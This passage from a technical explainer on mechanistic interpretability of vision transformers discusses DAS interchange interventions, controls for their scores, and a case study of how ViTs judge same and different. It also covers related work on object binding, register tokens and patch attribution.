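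They also ran a check that took less compute, keeping the trained network but replacing the learned rotation with a random one. At the location that mattered most, the IIA fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The lower figure is a floor for the score, but it doesn't measure overfitting, because the random rotation was not fitted to any data.

Neither control rules out every false positive. A trained ViT has much richer features than a random one, and a map could combine them into a variable that the network never uses. Testing rival algorithms on the same network helps, as it did with Alpaca. If DAS fits the midpoint hypothesis as well as the others, the fit is weak evidence for any of them. Testing on new content also helps, because a rotation for shape that still works on fruits absent from its training pairs can't depend on features specific to the fruits in those pairs.

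### Algorithms that fit only some inputs

In practice, the IIA usually falls between the floor and 100%, and different kinds of failure can produce the same score. Suppose an algorithm describes the fruit classifier perfectly on 80% of photographs and fails whenever the base or the source comes from the other 20%. With random pairs, the IIA is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$. A classifier that follows the algorithm only loosely on every photograph could also score 64%. Breaking the IIA down by base and by source image distinguishes the two cases.

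In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) handle such cases by using several simple algorithms and learning which one applies to each input. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on two toy tasks and found that a combination described the model more accurately than any single algorithm. For the fruit classifier, one algorithm might combine shape and colour, while another might recognise limes by the leaves around them. The method lets the experimenter choose how to trade off the share of inputs that the combined model explains against its IIA on those inputs.

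Another option is to keep a single algorithm and sort the inputs by whether the algorithm holds for them. Wu and colleagues did a simple version of this by splitting Alpaca's prompts by whether the model answered correctly. For the algorithm with two bounds, the highest IIA was 0.88 on the correct prompts and 0.71 on the incorrect ones. The pattern of scores across layers and tokens was also similar to that in the main experiment, with a correlation of 0.84. They take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in both cases but sometimes narrowly misses the right answer.

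Sorting is easy to abuse, because an experimenter who keeps only the pairs on which the swap worked gets an IIA of 100% for any algorithm and any network. The sorting rule has to depend only on the images, for example on whether they show leaves, and the experimenter has to find it on one set of photographs and measure the IIA on another. The experimenter should also report the share of photographs that the rule excludes, since an IIA of 95% on a tenth of the images supports a much narrower claim than 85% on all of them.

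## A full case: how vision transformers judge same and different

People can tell at a glance whether two objects are the same, and bees and ducklings can learn to do it. Image networks have done less well. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which convolutional networks did well on same-different tasks that resembled their training data, but much worse on another family of these tasks. High accuracy on familiar images is therefore weak evidence that a network compares objects.

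In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (NeurIPS 2024), Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues studied how ViTs that do well on same-different tasks compare objects. They conclude that the most successful networks work in two stages. A perceptual stage represents each object's colour and shape separately, and a relational stage then compares these representations. Their evidence comes from attention patterns, DAS and edits along probe directions, which differ considerably in how much they can establish.

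### Two tasks with coloured shapes

In the first task, called discrimination, every image shows two small objects on a white background. The answer is "same" if they match in both shape and colour, and "different" otherwise. With 16 shapes and 16 colours, there are 256 possible objects. The colours are noisy. For example, a red object's pixels have an average red value of 233 with a standard deviation of 10, and the values are redrawn for every image. Two red objects therefore never have identical pixels, so a network can't solve the task by comparing a single pixel from each.

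The second task has four objects in two pairs, one of which always sits in the top left corner. The network must classify whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one. Psychologists call this relational match-to-sample, and children under six struggle with it. It is the picture version of the equality task on which Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses the same task as an example. The obvious way to solve it is to work out an intermediate answer for each pair, whether its objects match, and then compare the two answers.

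Lepori and colleagues aligned the objects with the patch grid. In models with 32-pixel patches, each object lies within one patch, and in models with 16- or 14-pixel patches, it lies within a square of four patches, with a small random shift. This means they always know which tokens belong to each object, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs.

They fine-tuned six ViTs on 6,400 images per task, half with the answer "same" and half with the answer "different". Three of the models, CLIP, DINO and the ImageNet classifier, appeared in earlier sections. DINOv2 is DINO's successor, MAE was trained to fill in hidden patches of an image, and the sixth model started from random weights.

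| Pre-training | Images in pre-training (millions) | Discrimination, test accuracy (%) | Pair task, test accuracy (%) | Discrimination on photorealistic images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet | 14.2 | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 50.9 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| None | – | 80.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

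The discrimination scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 32,640 possible pairs of different objects, only 1,920 (5.9%) have the same colour and different shapes. If the "different" images are drawn at random from all these pairs, a network that compares only colours will fail on just that 5.9%. Since half the images are "same", its accuracy would be about 97%. CLIP and DINOv2 do better than this, but only an intervention can show that shape affects their answers.

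Memorising is another possible shortcut, because there are only 256 pairs of identical objects. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning on 32 objects, with each shape in only two colours, and testing on the other combinations of shape and colour. CLIP reached 98.5% on discrimination and 98.3% on the pair task. A CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, trained on all 256 objects, reached 95.8% on discrimination and 90.5% on the pair task with entirely new shapes and colours.

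### Attention within and between objects

The two stages first appeared in the attention patterns. For each attention head, Lepori and colleagues measured the share of attention from each object's tokens that went to patches outside that object. They took the larger of the two objects' shares in each image and averaged it over 1,000 images. This average is the head's score, which is near 0 for a local head and near 1 for a global one.

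In CLIP ViT-B/16, local heads dominate the first half of the network and global heads dominate the second. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 5 is the sixth of twelve. Attention within an object peaks at layer 3. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaks at layer 6 in the discrimination task and layer 5 in the pair task. In the pair task, attention between the two pairs peaks later still. A person solving the pair task by hand would follow the same order. DINOv2 shows a similar sequence, though less cleanly, and the ImageNet model shows it loosely. DINO and MAE mix local and global heads throughout, and the network trained from scratch on discrimination has hardly any local heads.

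A head can count as global without comparing anything. If it spreads its attention evenly over the 196 patches, 192/196, or 98%, of that attention goes outside an object of four patches. Training must have shaped the local heads, though. After layer 6, nearly all the attention from CLIP's object tokens goes to the blank background, not to the other object. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network stores information in some background tokens. If so, a head could compare two objects by attending to a background token that holds information about one of them, and the measure would not count this as attention between objects.

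A token's position is an unreliable guide to its content, even within one object. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) found that in pre-trained ViTs, the tokens for one part of an object contain much information about its other parts. An attention pattern therefore shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it gets from them. The head scores also leave out the class token, so they don't show how the result of a comparison reaches the output.

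### Moving a colour or a shape

DAS can test whether the object tokens hold colour and shape in a form that affects the answer. The high-level causal model has a shape and a colour for each object. It compares the shapes and the colours separately, and outputs "same" if both match. Lepori and colleagues trained separate alignments for colour and shape at every layer, using a version of DAS that learns which rotated coordinates to swap.

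The researchers chose the images so that other kinds of transfer would give the wrong answer. Suppose the base image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, and the source image shows a brown object next to a different object. The right answer for both images is "different". If the swap transfers only the colour brown to the orange cross, the network should answer "same". In the reverse case, each image shows a matching pair, but the two pairs differ in colour. Giving one of the base objects the source's colour should then change the answer from "same" to "different". The table shows what each kind of transfer would do in the colour test.

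| What the swap moves | Base "different", should become "same" | Base "same", should become "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | wrong | wrong |
| The source image's answer | wrong | wrong |
| The whole object, where the source's shape is different | wrong | right |
| Only the colour | right | right |

The "different" bases are the stronger test, because only one of the 16 colours makes the pair match. With a "same" base, almost any change to one object gives the right answer, even if it only damages the object's representation. If both kinds of base are equally common, a swap that moves whole objects scores about 50%, so only an accuracy well above that is evidence that the model represents colour separately. Reporting accuracy for each kind of base would make the result easier to judge than reporting the average.

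A further complication in ViT-B/16 is that an object covers four tokens. Lepori and colleagues trained a single swap for all four and shuffled the source object's tokens during training, so the base object's top-right token might receive its new shape from the source's bottom-left token. This can work only if each token describes the whole object. That is easy for colour, since every quarter of a brown cross is brown, but much harder for shape, because a quarter of a cross could belong to several shapes until attention brings in information from the other three quarters.

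When they measured accuracy, however, they put each token back in its matching position, so a top-right token went to the top right. The reported accuracy comes from an easier swap than the one used in training. A test with shuffled tokens would show more directly whether each token holds the full shape.

In CLIP and DINOv2, swaps of colour and swaps of shape both succeeded in the early layers, for both tasks. This is good evidence that the two properties occupy separate coordinates in those layers and that the models use both. In CLIP, swaps at the object tokens from layer 5 onward did no better than chance, and some did worse. Scores can fall below chance in the discrimination task because every test pair calls for a changed answer, so a swap with no effect scores 0%. These results suggest that the colour and shape coordinates of CLIP's object tokens have largely stopped influencing the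 answer by layer 5.

The other models scored lower, even though their alignments were just as flexible. This makes it less likely that DAS could have produced CLIP's result in any network. Running DAS on an untrained ViT, the control described in the previous section, would test this more directly.

As a further control, Lepori and colleagues took the information from the wrong object in the source image. If every object token summarised all the colours in the image, the wrong object should have worked as well as the right one, but it did no better than chance. They point out that this control can still turn "same" into "different", so a score above zero is expected.

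### The shortcut in the pair task

Lepori and colleagues explain a weakness in their DAS result for the pair task. In this task, the source image is a copy of the base image with one change. To recolour an object in the bottom pair, for example, the experimenter uses a source in which one object in the top pair has the new colour. The swap should then carry that colour to the bottom pair.

If the two top objects match in the base image, recolouring one of them breaks the match, so the correct answer for the source image is the opposite of the base's. The swap is also supposed to reverse the base's answer, so a swap that only copied the source's final answer would succeed without transferring any colour information. If the top objects do not match in the base, the source has the same answer as the base, and copying it would fail.

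Copying always works when both pairs in the base match, which is the case for a quarter of the images. It works half the time when one pair matches, which is the case for half the images, and never when neither pair does. Its expected accuracy is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.5$$

Lepori and colleagues think this may be why accuracy in the pair task stays around 50% in the deeper layers instead of falling towards zero, as it would with an ineffective swap. Copying alone cannot explain the higher accuracy in the early layers. One could check for copying by splitting the test pairs according to whether the source object came from a matching pair. A swap that copies the answer would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other, while a swap that moves colour should do about equally well on both.

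### Colours that no object has

If the network compares objects by a general rule, the rule should also work for colours and shapes that are new to the network. Lepori and colleagues tested this using the coordinates that DAS had found. For example, they took a pair that differed only in colour and wrote the same new vector into the colour coordinates of both objects, which should change the network's answer to "same" if the rule is general. They also took a matching pair and wrote a different new vector into each object, which should change the answer to "different".

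Lepori and colleagues made the new vectors in four ways. Adding the colour vectors of two real objects worked best, and averaging them worked somewhat less well. Drawing each coordinate at random from the range seen in real objects had limited success, and vectors of pure random noise failed. All four did best at layers 2 and 3. They call the comparison "somewhat abstract" because it extends to mixtures of known colours but not to arbitrary vectors. Since it works on mixtures, it can't be a memorised list of objects.

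The average of two vectors is half their sum, so the first two methods differ only in the length of the resulting vector. The longer vector works better, which suggests that the comparison depends on how strongly a colour is present as well as which colour it is. Another difference between the methods might have distorted the results in ViT-B/16. The sums and averages gave each of an object's four tokens its own vector, but the random methods put the same vector into all four, which may be unusual. This probably isn't the main reason for the failures, because the results were broadly similar in CLIP with 32-pixel patches, where an object has only one token.

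### Flipping the relation of a pair

In the pair task, the network should at some point hold an intermediate answer for each pair. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to read "same" or "different" from the tokens of one pair. In CLIP, the probe's accuracy reached ceiling around layer 5 and stayed there through the final layer.

A linear probe cannot produce this answer from separate descriptions of the two objects. Suppose it could, with $f$ for what the first object's colour adds to the score and $g$ for what the second's adds, and a score above 0 meaning "same" (any constant can go into $f$). It would need

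$$f(\text{red}) + g(\text{red}) > 0, \qquad f(\text{blue}) + g(\text{blue}) > 0$$

$$f(\text{red}) + g(\text{blue}) < 0, \qquad f(\text{blue}) + g(\text{red}) < 0$$

The two sums in the first line have the same total as the two in the second, and this total can't be both positive and negative. So when the probe succeeds, the network must already have combined information from the two objects.

Lepori and colleagues edited the result to find out whether the later layers use it. The probe has one weight vector for each answer, $d_{\mathrm{same}}$ and $d_{\mathrm{diff}}$. They took a pair of identical objects, added $d_{\mathrm{diff}}$ to its tokens, and checked whether the network treated the pair as different. Changing the relation of one pair should always reverse the final answer. The edit worked reliably at layer 5, but its success rate dropped steeply in later layers, even though the probe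 could still decode the relation well.

The relation is thus readable in the object tokens at layers where changing it along the probe direction has little effect. The network may have copied the relation to background tokens or the class token by layer 6, so that later layers no longer use what remains in the object tokens. This explanation fits the attention patterns. Alternatively, the later layers may use the relation along a different direction from the probe's. The edit may also be too small, since a token's vector can grow as blocks add to it and Lepori and colleagues added the probe weights without rescaling them. They tried half and double the size, but only for the DINO and ImageNet models. Repeating the edit in CLIP at several sizes, and on the background tokens, would help separate these explanations.

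As a control, they added the direction for the label the pair already had, such as $d_{\mathrm{same}}$ for two identical objects, and this had little effect at any layer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, every training step changes the two weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts, so if both start out small, $d_{\mathrm{diff}}$ ends up close to $-d_{\mathrm{same}}$. The control therefore pushes the state about as far along the same line as the edit does, but in the opposite direction. This rules out the possibility that any push of that size along the line would disrupt the network enough to change the answer.

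This leaves open whether the line is special, because pushing an identical pair further towards "same" would be harmless even if many unrelated directions could flip the answer. Adding a random vector of equal length would show how often an arbitrary push flips it. But as with Sanghavi's depth probes, the network may hardly respond to a random direction in 768 dimensions. A stricter control would shift the colour of both objects in a pair by the same amount, scaled to the length of the original edit. The network responds to colour at some layers, but this shift should not change whether the two objects are the same or different.

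The edit's success at layer 5 is evidence that the representation of "same" is abstract, because the same vector works for pairs of many shapes and colours. The edit also worked very well in DINOv2. It worked much less well in the DINO, ImageNet and MAE models, and Lepori and colleagues infer that these models don't have a single representation of "same" that is independent of what the objects look like. Yet these models are 88 to 93% accurate on the pair task. As the section on probes explained, the best direction for reading a property can be a poor one for editing it, so the weaker results may be partly due to the probe. Running DAS on the relation, as Geiger and colleagues did for their equality network, would be a fairer test of these models.

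### Separate properties and generalisation

A network that represents colour and shape separately might cope better with new combinations of them. For the models fine-tuned on only 32 objects, Lepori and colleagues compared the success of the DAS swaps with the models' accuracy on familiar objects, on new combinations, and on entirely new shapes and colours. In all three cases, the models with more successful swaps were also more accurate.

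This comparison involves six models for discrimination and five for the pair task, where the network trained from scratch never got beyond chance. On new combinations in the discrimination task, the five pre-trained models scored between 94.7% and 98.5%, while the network trained from scratch scored 76.0%, so that one model could account for much of the trend. The two measures also overlap, because a swap often puts a colour on a shape that never had it in training. A model that fails on new combinations may therefore fail the swap test for the same reason. Lepori and colleagues say the correlation is "not extremely surprising" given how they built the images.

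They also tried to give untrained networks the two features they had found in CLIP by adding losses during training. The disentanglement loss uses probes at layer 3 to predict shape from one half of each object token's coordinates and colour from the other half. The pipeline loss rewards attention within objects at layers 3 to 5 and between the objects of a pair at layers 6 and 7. For the pair task, it also rewards attention between pairs at layers 8 and 9. All the networks in the table started from random weights and learned from 32 objects.

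| Task | Additional loss | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on new combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | None | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Discrimination | Disentanglement | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Discrimination | Pipeline | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Pair task | None | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Pair task | Disentanglement | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Pair task | Pipeline | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Pair task | Both | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either loss is enough for discrimination, but the pair task needs both. With the pipeline loss alone, the network got 66.1% of the training images right and stayed at chance on the test images, so what it learned was specific to the training images. A breakdown of the pipeline loss shows that rewarding attention between the objects of a pair does most of the work. Together with disentanglement it gave 85.6%, and without it no combination got beyond about 51%. (The breakdown gives 91.4% for all the losses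 together, where the main results have 94.1%, so differences of a few points may not mean much.)

These experiments intervene on training and show that the two features help a ViT learn the tasks, but they can't show that CLIP solves the tasks in the same way. The disentanglement loss also gives the network the correct colour and shape of every object, which could help even without separation. A network whose probes could read both properties from all 768 coordinates would get the same information without having to separate them. If it learned the pair task equally well, the extra labels would explain the gain.

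### How much of the two-stage account is causal

Interventions support the order of the stages. In CLIP, swapping an object's colour or shape affects the answer only when done in the early layers. Changing the relation along the probe direction works at layer 5, just where those swaps stop working. These results suggest a progression from properties to relations, independently of the evidence from attention heads.

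The only evidence linking this progression to the heads is the attention patterns. Lepori and colleagues did not disable any local heads to test whether the object descriptions still formed, or any global heads to test whether the comparison still worked. They leave finding the responsible heads and MLPs to future work. The accuracy table contains some evidence against a close link. MAE has no visible division into stages, yet it scored 98.0% on discrimination and 93.4% on the pair task. The ImageNet model, which loosely shows the division, scored lower than MAE on the pair task.

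The photorealistic test supports the same conclusion. Lepori and colleagues used the 3D program Blender to make 1,024 pictures, each showing two objects on a table in a sunlit room. The pictures drew on 16 different objects, with varied textures and camera angles, and some objects were partly hidden. The networks were tested on them without further training. CLIP, which had been fine-tuned on flat coloured shapes, answered 93.9% correctly. DINOv2 scored 48.0%, which is no better than guessing, although its attention still passed through two stages, a little less distinctly than CLIP's. A network can therefore have the attention pattern and still fail at the comparison. The study reports only attention patterns and accuracy for these pictures, so it is unknown whether CLIP uses its colour and shape coordinates on them.

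Blocking attention, much as Vilas and colleagues did for patch tokens, would test the role of the heads directly. If the two-stage account is right, blocking all attention between the two objects at layers 0 to 3 should barely reduce accuracy in the discrimination task, while blocking it at layers 5 to 7 should reduce accuracy to chance. The experimenter would also have to block the indirect path through the background tokens. Otherwise, a null result would be weak evidence, because information could still pass between the objects along that path.

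Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pre-training data, and not the training method, explains why CLIP and DINOv2 have the clearest stages. But these two models differ from the other four in both training method and data, so we can't tell from the comparison which matters. That would require training the same kind of model on data sets of different sizes.

### Later work on objects and relations

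On a white background with aligned patches, it is easy to group the tokens of an object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, studied the grouping in photographs. Their probe takes two patch tokens $x$ and $y$ and predicts whether they belong to the same object:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big)$$

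This formula multiplies the two tokens' coordinates, unlike a weighted sum, so it can express a match between them. Its accuracy was 90.2% in a large DINOv2 model, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different objects". It scored 84.2% in a classifier trained on ImageNet, 82.9% in CLIP and only 76.3% in MAE.

The within-object attention in CLIP's early layers would be useful only if the network has such a signal, and these results suggest that the signal is available in real scenes too. The evidence that attention follows the signal is weaker. In the middle layers of DINOv2, attention weights correlated with the probe's scores at 0.16 in one case and 0.20 in another. Li and colleagues also took the part of each patch's state that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. Accuracy in outlining individual objects, measured by overlap with the true outlines, fell from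 35.1% to 28.2%. They say that this does not establish a causal relationship between grouping and performance. Shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of the state would show how much of the loss comes from disturbance alone.

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, October 2026) reports two similar stages in models that take images and text together. Each model received two sample images that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, and a made-up name. It then had to choose whether the name applied to an image with the same pattern but new objects or to one with the old objects but without the pattern. In models that usually chose the pattern, the early layers represented the samples as more similar to the image with the old objects, and the later layers represented them as more similar to the image with the same pattern.

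Minegishi and colleagues describe the work of Lepori and colleagues as the closest to their own. However, their study examines the layers of a language model rather than an image encoder, and its task is different (choosing between two candidates), so it is not a replication. It goes further on attention heads. In the 30-layer model Gemma-4-26B, setting the three strongest "relational" heads to zero reduced how often the model chose the pattern from 100% to 50%, over 30 trials that each ran in both answer orders. With those heads still set to zero, the rate returned to 100% when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

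The heads may carry only the letter of the answer, because the test used to find them doesn't rule this out. The base and the source contained the same images with the two candidates swapped, so the correct answer was "A" in one and "B" in the other. A head that carried only the letter would pass this test without representing any relation. The strongest head is in layer 28, close to the output, where one would expect such a head. Since every trial appears in both orders, a model that has lost the letter and always answers "A" would choose the pattern exactly 50% of the time.

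On ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, zeroing these three heads lowered the share of correct cells more than zeroing three random heads did, which suggests that these three have a broader role. One could test whether they carry the relation itself by patching between trials that have different patterns but the same correct letter. Patching a head that carries only the letter would have no effect.

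## Choosing variables, locations and counterfactual images

Lepori and colleagues drew their objects on a white background, in patches they chose in advance. With text, an experimenter can replace "lemon" with "lime" and leave every other word in place. Photographs are harder to work with because the patches a lemon covers vary from picture to picture, and few pairs of photographs differ only in the colour of the fruit. Anyone running interchange interventions on photographs therefore has to decide which tokens to swap, where to get suitable source images and which variables to test.

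### Matching the tokens of two images

The simplest option is a patch-aligned swap, which gives each token in the base image the value of the token at the same grid position in the source. Suppose a fruit fills a square of 4 × 4 patches in both images, but sits two patches lower and two further right in the source. The two squares overlap in only four patches, so swapping the 16 tokens of the base fruit brings in four tokens from the source fruit and 12 from the table around it. If the answer stays the same, the colour may be stored elsewhere, or the swap may have copied too little of the fruit.

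A whole-object swap pairs tokens by their place within the object, so the top-left token of one fruit goes to the top left of the other. The experimenter needs the outlines of both objects and a way to pair tokens when the sizes differ. The moved tokens may carry information about their old position. DAS can swap colour without moving that information if position and colour occupy separate coordinates.

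The experimenter can also swap at all positions. Swapping complete tokens would only reproduce the source's answer, but swapping a few rotated coordinates in each token is a real test and requires no outlines.

| Swap | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-aligned | The object covers the same patches in both images | A moved object leaves most of its tokens behind |
| Whole-object | Outlines of both objects and a way to pair their tokens | The tokens bring their old position with them |
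| Some coordinates at every position | The coordinates mean the same thing at every position | The source's colour lands where the source's fruit was, perhaps on the base's table |

For colour, one can avoid the last problem by averaging the source's coordinates over the tokens of its fruit and writing the average into every token of the base's fruit. This is less suitable for shape, because different parts of an object may contribute different information about its shape.

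Which token to patch also depends on the layer. In the counting ViT described earlier, one image contains objects A and B, and the other contains only A. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports that patching B's token into the one-object image changed the count from 1 to 2 only in early layers. In the middle layers, patching A's token from the one-object image into the two-object image changed the count from 2 to 1. Patching only B's token in the middle layers would have missed this effect.

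The place to edit the image can differ from the place to edit the internal state, so a map of where a feature is active isn't enough to choose both. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) compares two ways of finding the image patches that activate a feature. One takes the patches where the feature is most active, and the other uses an attribution method to trace the activity back to the input. When pasted alone onto a blank canvas, the traced patches reactivated the feature much more strongly than the most active patches did.

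### Information stored in background tokens

A ViT can store information about the whole image in a patch of plain background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes patch tokens with much longer vectors than the rest, called high-norm or outlier tokens. A linear classifier predicted the image's class much more accurately from a single high-norm token than from a single ordinary one, although high-norm tokens retain less information about their own patch. The paper's hypothesis is that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant tokens and use them to store, process and retrieve global information.

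The proposed remedy adds a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input. The network can use them as storage and discards them at the end. This remedy requires retraining, which *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids. That paper identifies a small set of "register neurons" that create the outliers by adding large values to certain tokens. Redirecting these values to an extra, untrained token gives results comparable to those of trained registers. This intervention supports a causal claim about how the outliers arise, which the classifier test does not because it is only a probe.

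Vision models can store information about an object in background tokens, which makes a null result from swapping the object's own tokens hard to interpret. Suppose attention copies "green" from a lime's tokens to a background token in block 6, and from there to the class token in block 9. Swapping all the lime's tokens after block 7 would leave the answer unchanged, even though the network still uses the colour. Swapping each background token with the one at the same position in the other image could also fail, because the colour may be stored in the top left of one image and the bottom right of the other.

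Outlier tokens are easy to find by their length. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) sets the threshold at the 98th percentile of each model's token lengths, which would give about four outliers per image in ViT-B/16. But this threshold marks 2% of tokens in any model, even one without unusual tokens, so one should first check whether the longest tokens form a separate group. Registers are simpler to swap than outliers because each register has a fixed place in the sequence.

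Swapping only the register tokens may not be enough. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) finds that the features of register tokens align more with high-level concepts, while those of outlier tokens relate more to structure and texture. If the two kinds of token have different functions, they need to be tested separately.

To find out whether information has moved, the experimenter can swap everything except the object's tokens. If this produces the source's answer and swapping only the object's tokens has no effect, the later blocks must be getting the information from other tokens. Groups of tokens can also interact. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* compares such groups in nine models that take both images and text. In Qwen2-VL, swapping the image tokens achieved 70% of the effect of swapping the full sequence. Swapping only the text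 tokens changed at most 2% of answers in any model. The text tokens therefore seem to contribute to the full effect in Qwen2-VL, even though swapping them alone does almost nothing.

### Scoring patches with internal swaps

An attribution map shows how much each part of an image contributes to the network's answer. Most methods calculate it from gradients or attention weights, or by changing the image. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use internal swaps instead. In their method, CAAP, the photograph is the source and a blank white image is the base. For each patch $p$, they copy the states of that patch and its immediate neighbours, a 3 × 3 square $S(p)$, from the photograph's run into the blank image's run. They do this in every layer up to two thirds of the network's depth, or 16 of the 24 blocks in a ViT-L. The patch's score is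 the resulting score for the class $y$:

$$A(p) = F_y\big(x_{\mathrm{blank}} \,;\, h_{\ell,S(p)} \leftarrow h_{\ell,S(p)}(x) \ \text{ for } \ell = 1, \ldots, \lceil 2L/3 \rceil\big)$$

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods on ImageNet. Their deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts of the photograph first, which should quickly lower the class score. Their insertion test starts with a blurred copy and reveals those parts first, which should quickly raise the class score. The table gives the average class score during insertion minus the average during deletion. The pointing game measures the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

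| Model | Insertion minus deletion, CAAP | Best other method | Pointing game, CAAP (%) | Best other method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.75 | 22.79 | 73.44 | 53.12 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.52 | 30.97 | 74.22 | 56.25 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 36.98 | 28.51 | 41.41 | 45.31 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.28 | 35.77 | 82.81 | 70.31 |

CAAP does best in six of the eight comparisons. The pointing-game results have standard errors of about 4 points, so CAAP's deficit on DINOv2 may be due to chance. On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, two other methods have better insertion-minus-deletion scores.

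The tests of CAAP's settings can help choose a location in any swap experiment. Copying a single token gave worse results than copying any of the larger neighbourhoods. But larger neighbourhoods make the map less precise, because the squares around two adjacent patches share six of their nine tokens. Results were best when the copying stopped at an intermediate layer. Izadi and colleagues explain that early states contain little evidence about the class, while late states mix the object with the rest of the scene. The colour of the blank image hardly mattered.

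A high score means that nine tokens are enough to raise the class score in an otherwise blank image. The evidence may come from outside those nine patches, because their tokens already contain information from the rest of the photograph. A background token that stores the class could therefore score highly. This might explain the low pointing-game result on DINOv2, where all ten other methods also stayed below 46%. Checking whether the misplaced maxima fall on high-norm tokens would test this explanation.

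CAAP can also underestimate a patch's contribution. It keeps the blank image's other patch tokens at their stored values, so it leaves out information from the patch that would normally reach the class token through those tokens.

### Rotations for convolutional maps

In a convolutional network, the experimenter must decide whether DAS may combine different positions. For a standard 224 × 224 image, the last stage of ResNet-18 produces a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 512 channels each, or 25,088 numbers. To combine positions, DAS can flatten the grid into one vector, but the rotation then has 25,088² entries, about 629 million. At four bytes per entry, the rotation takes 2.5 gigabytes of memory. Training it with the optimiser Adam takes about 10 gigabytes, because each entry also needs a gradient and two running averages. A single rotation of the 512 channels, shared by all positions, has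 only 262,144 entries.

The flattened rotation can find a variable that exists only as a pattern across positions, such as "the left object is larger than the right one". But it treats a lemon at the top left and a lemon at the bottom right as unrelated, so its training pairs must cover every position. The shared rotation relies on a direction in the channels meaning the same thing everywhere. This is plausible because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, but the shared rotation can't find variables that depend on comparing positions. A separate rotation for each position would have 12.8 million entries in total and could give each position its own directions, but it still couldn't combine positions.

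Memory need not decide between the flattened and shared versions, because a swap of $k$ coordinates uses only $k$ rows of the rotation. For $k = 8$, the flattened version can store only those rows, which contain 8 × 25,088 = 200,704 numbers. It could still overfit, because a rotation used this way has $k(n-k)$ free parameters for a state of $n$ numbers, which gives 200,640 for the flattened version and 4,032 for the shared version.

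Swapping activations after the final pooling step avoids having to choose which positions to swap, because ResNet-18 averages the 49 positions into 512 numbers at that step. But only the class head comes after it, so the experiment would show little about how the network uses a property to classify the image.

### Rendered, edited and natural images

Rendered scenes give the most control, because an experimenter can set shape, colour, position and lighting separately in a 3D program and produce any combination, such as a lemon-yellow lime. But a network trained on photographs may process renderings differently, so results from rendered scenes may not carry over to photographs.

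Edited images keep most of the original scene. *V-SEAM* (2025) changes attributes, objects or relations in an image and uses the edited image for activation patching in vision-language models. Changing a red apple to green tests a more specific hypothesis than covering the whole apple with noise. However, the editing tool may also alter shadows or fine texture, and the network may respond to those changes. To control for this, the experimenter can run the base image through the same tool, replacing red with the same red, so that both images contain similar traces of editing.

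Pairs of unedited photographs avoid traces of editing, but close matches are rare. If five other yes-or-no properties are independent and evenly split, only 1 in 32 random pairs agrees on all five. Even those pairs may differ in properties that nobody listed. Rendered scenes, edited photographs and unedited photographs have different weaknesses, so one can train a rotation on rendered scenes and test it unchanged on photographs. Success on the photographs could not come from quirks of the renderings alone.

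### Sources that differ in one property

A source that differs from the base only in the property under test is a poor choice for testing a subspace. If only the background colour differs, swapping the entire state, which always reproduces the source's answer, transfers the background colour and nothing else. DAS is then not penalised for swapping too much, so its training does not favour a small subspace for background colour. An IIA of 95% could simply mean that the network gives the expected answer to 95% of the source images, which can be measured without looking inside the network.

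A student project from a 2024 Stanford course used sources of this kind. Bunnapradist, in *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, fine-tuned ResNet-18 on drawings of two shapes on a coloured background, with three made-up classes:

| Class | Shapes | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Blicket | Purple circle, green square | Yellow |
| Dax | Purple circle, red triangle | Pink |
| Wug | Green square, red triangle | Blue |

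The network classified all training and test images correctly. Bunnapradist then made 60 pairs of base and source images for each of three properties. Each source was a copy of its base with that one property changed to the value typical of another class, and that class was the expected answer. For example, the source for a blicket could be the same drawing on a blue background, with "wug" as the expected answer. DAS reached an IIA of 95% for background colour, 76% for shape colour and 68% for shape type. Bunnapradist concludes that the network relies most on background colour and calls this a shortcut.

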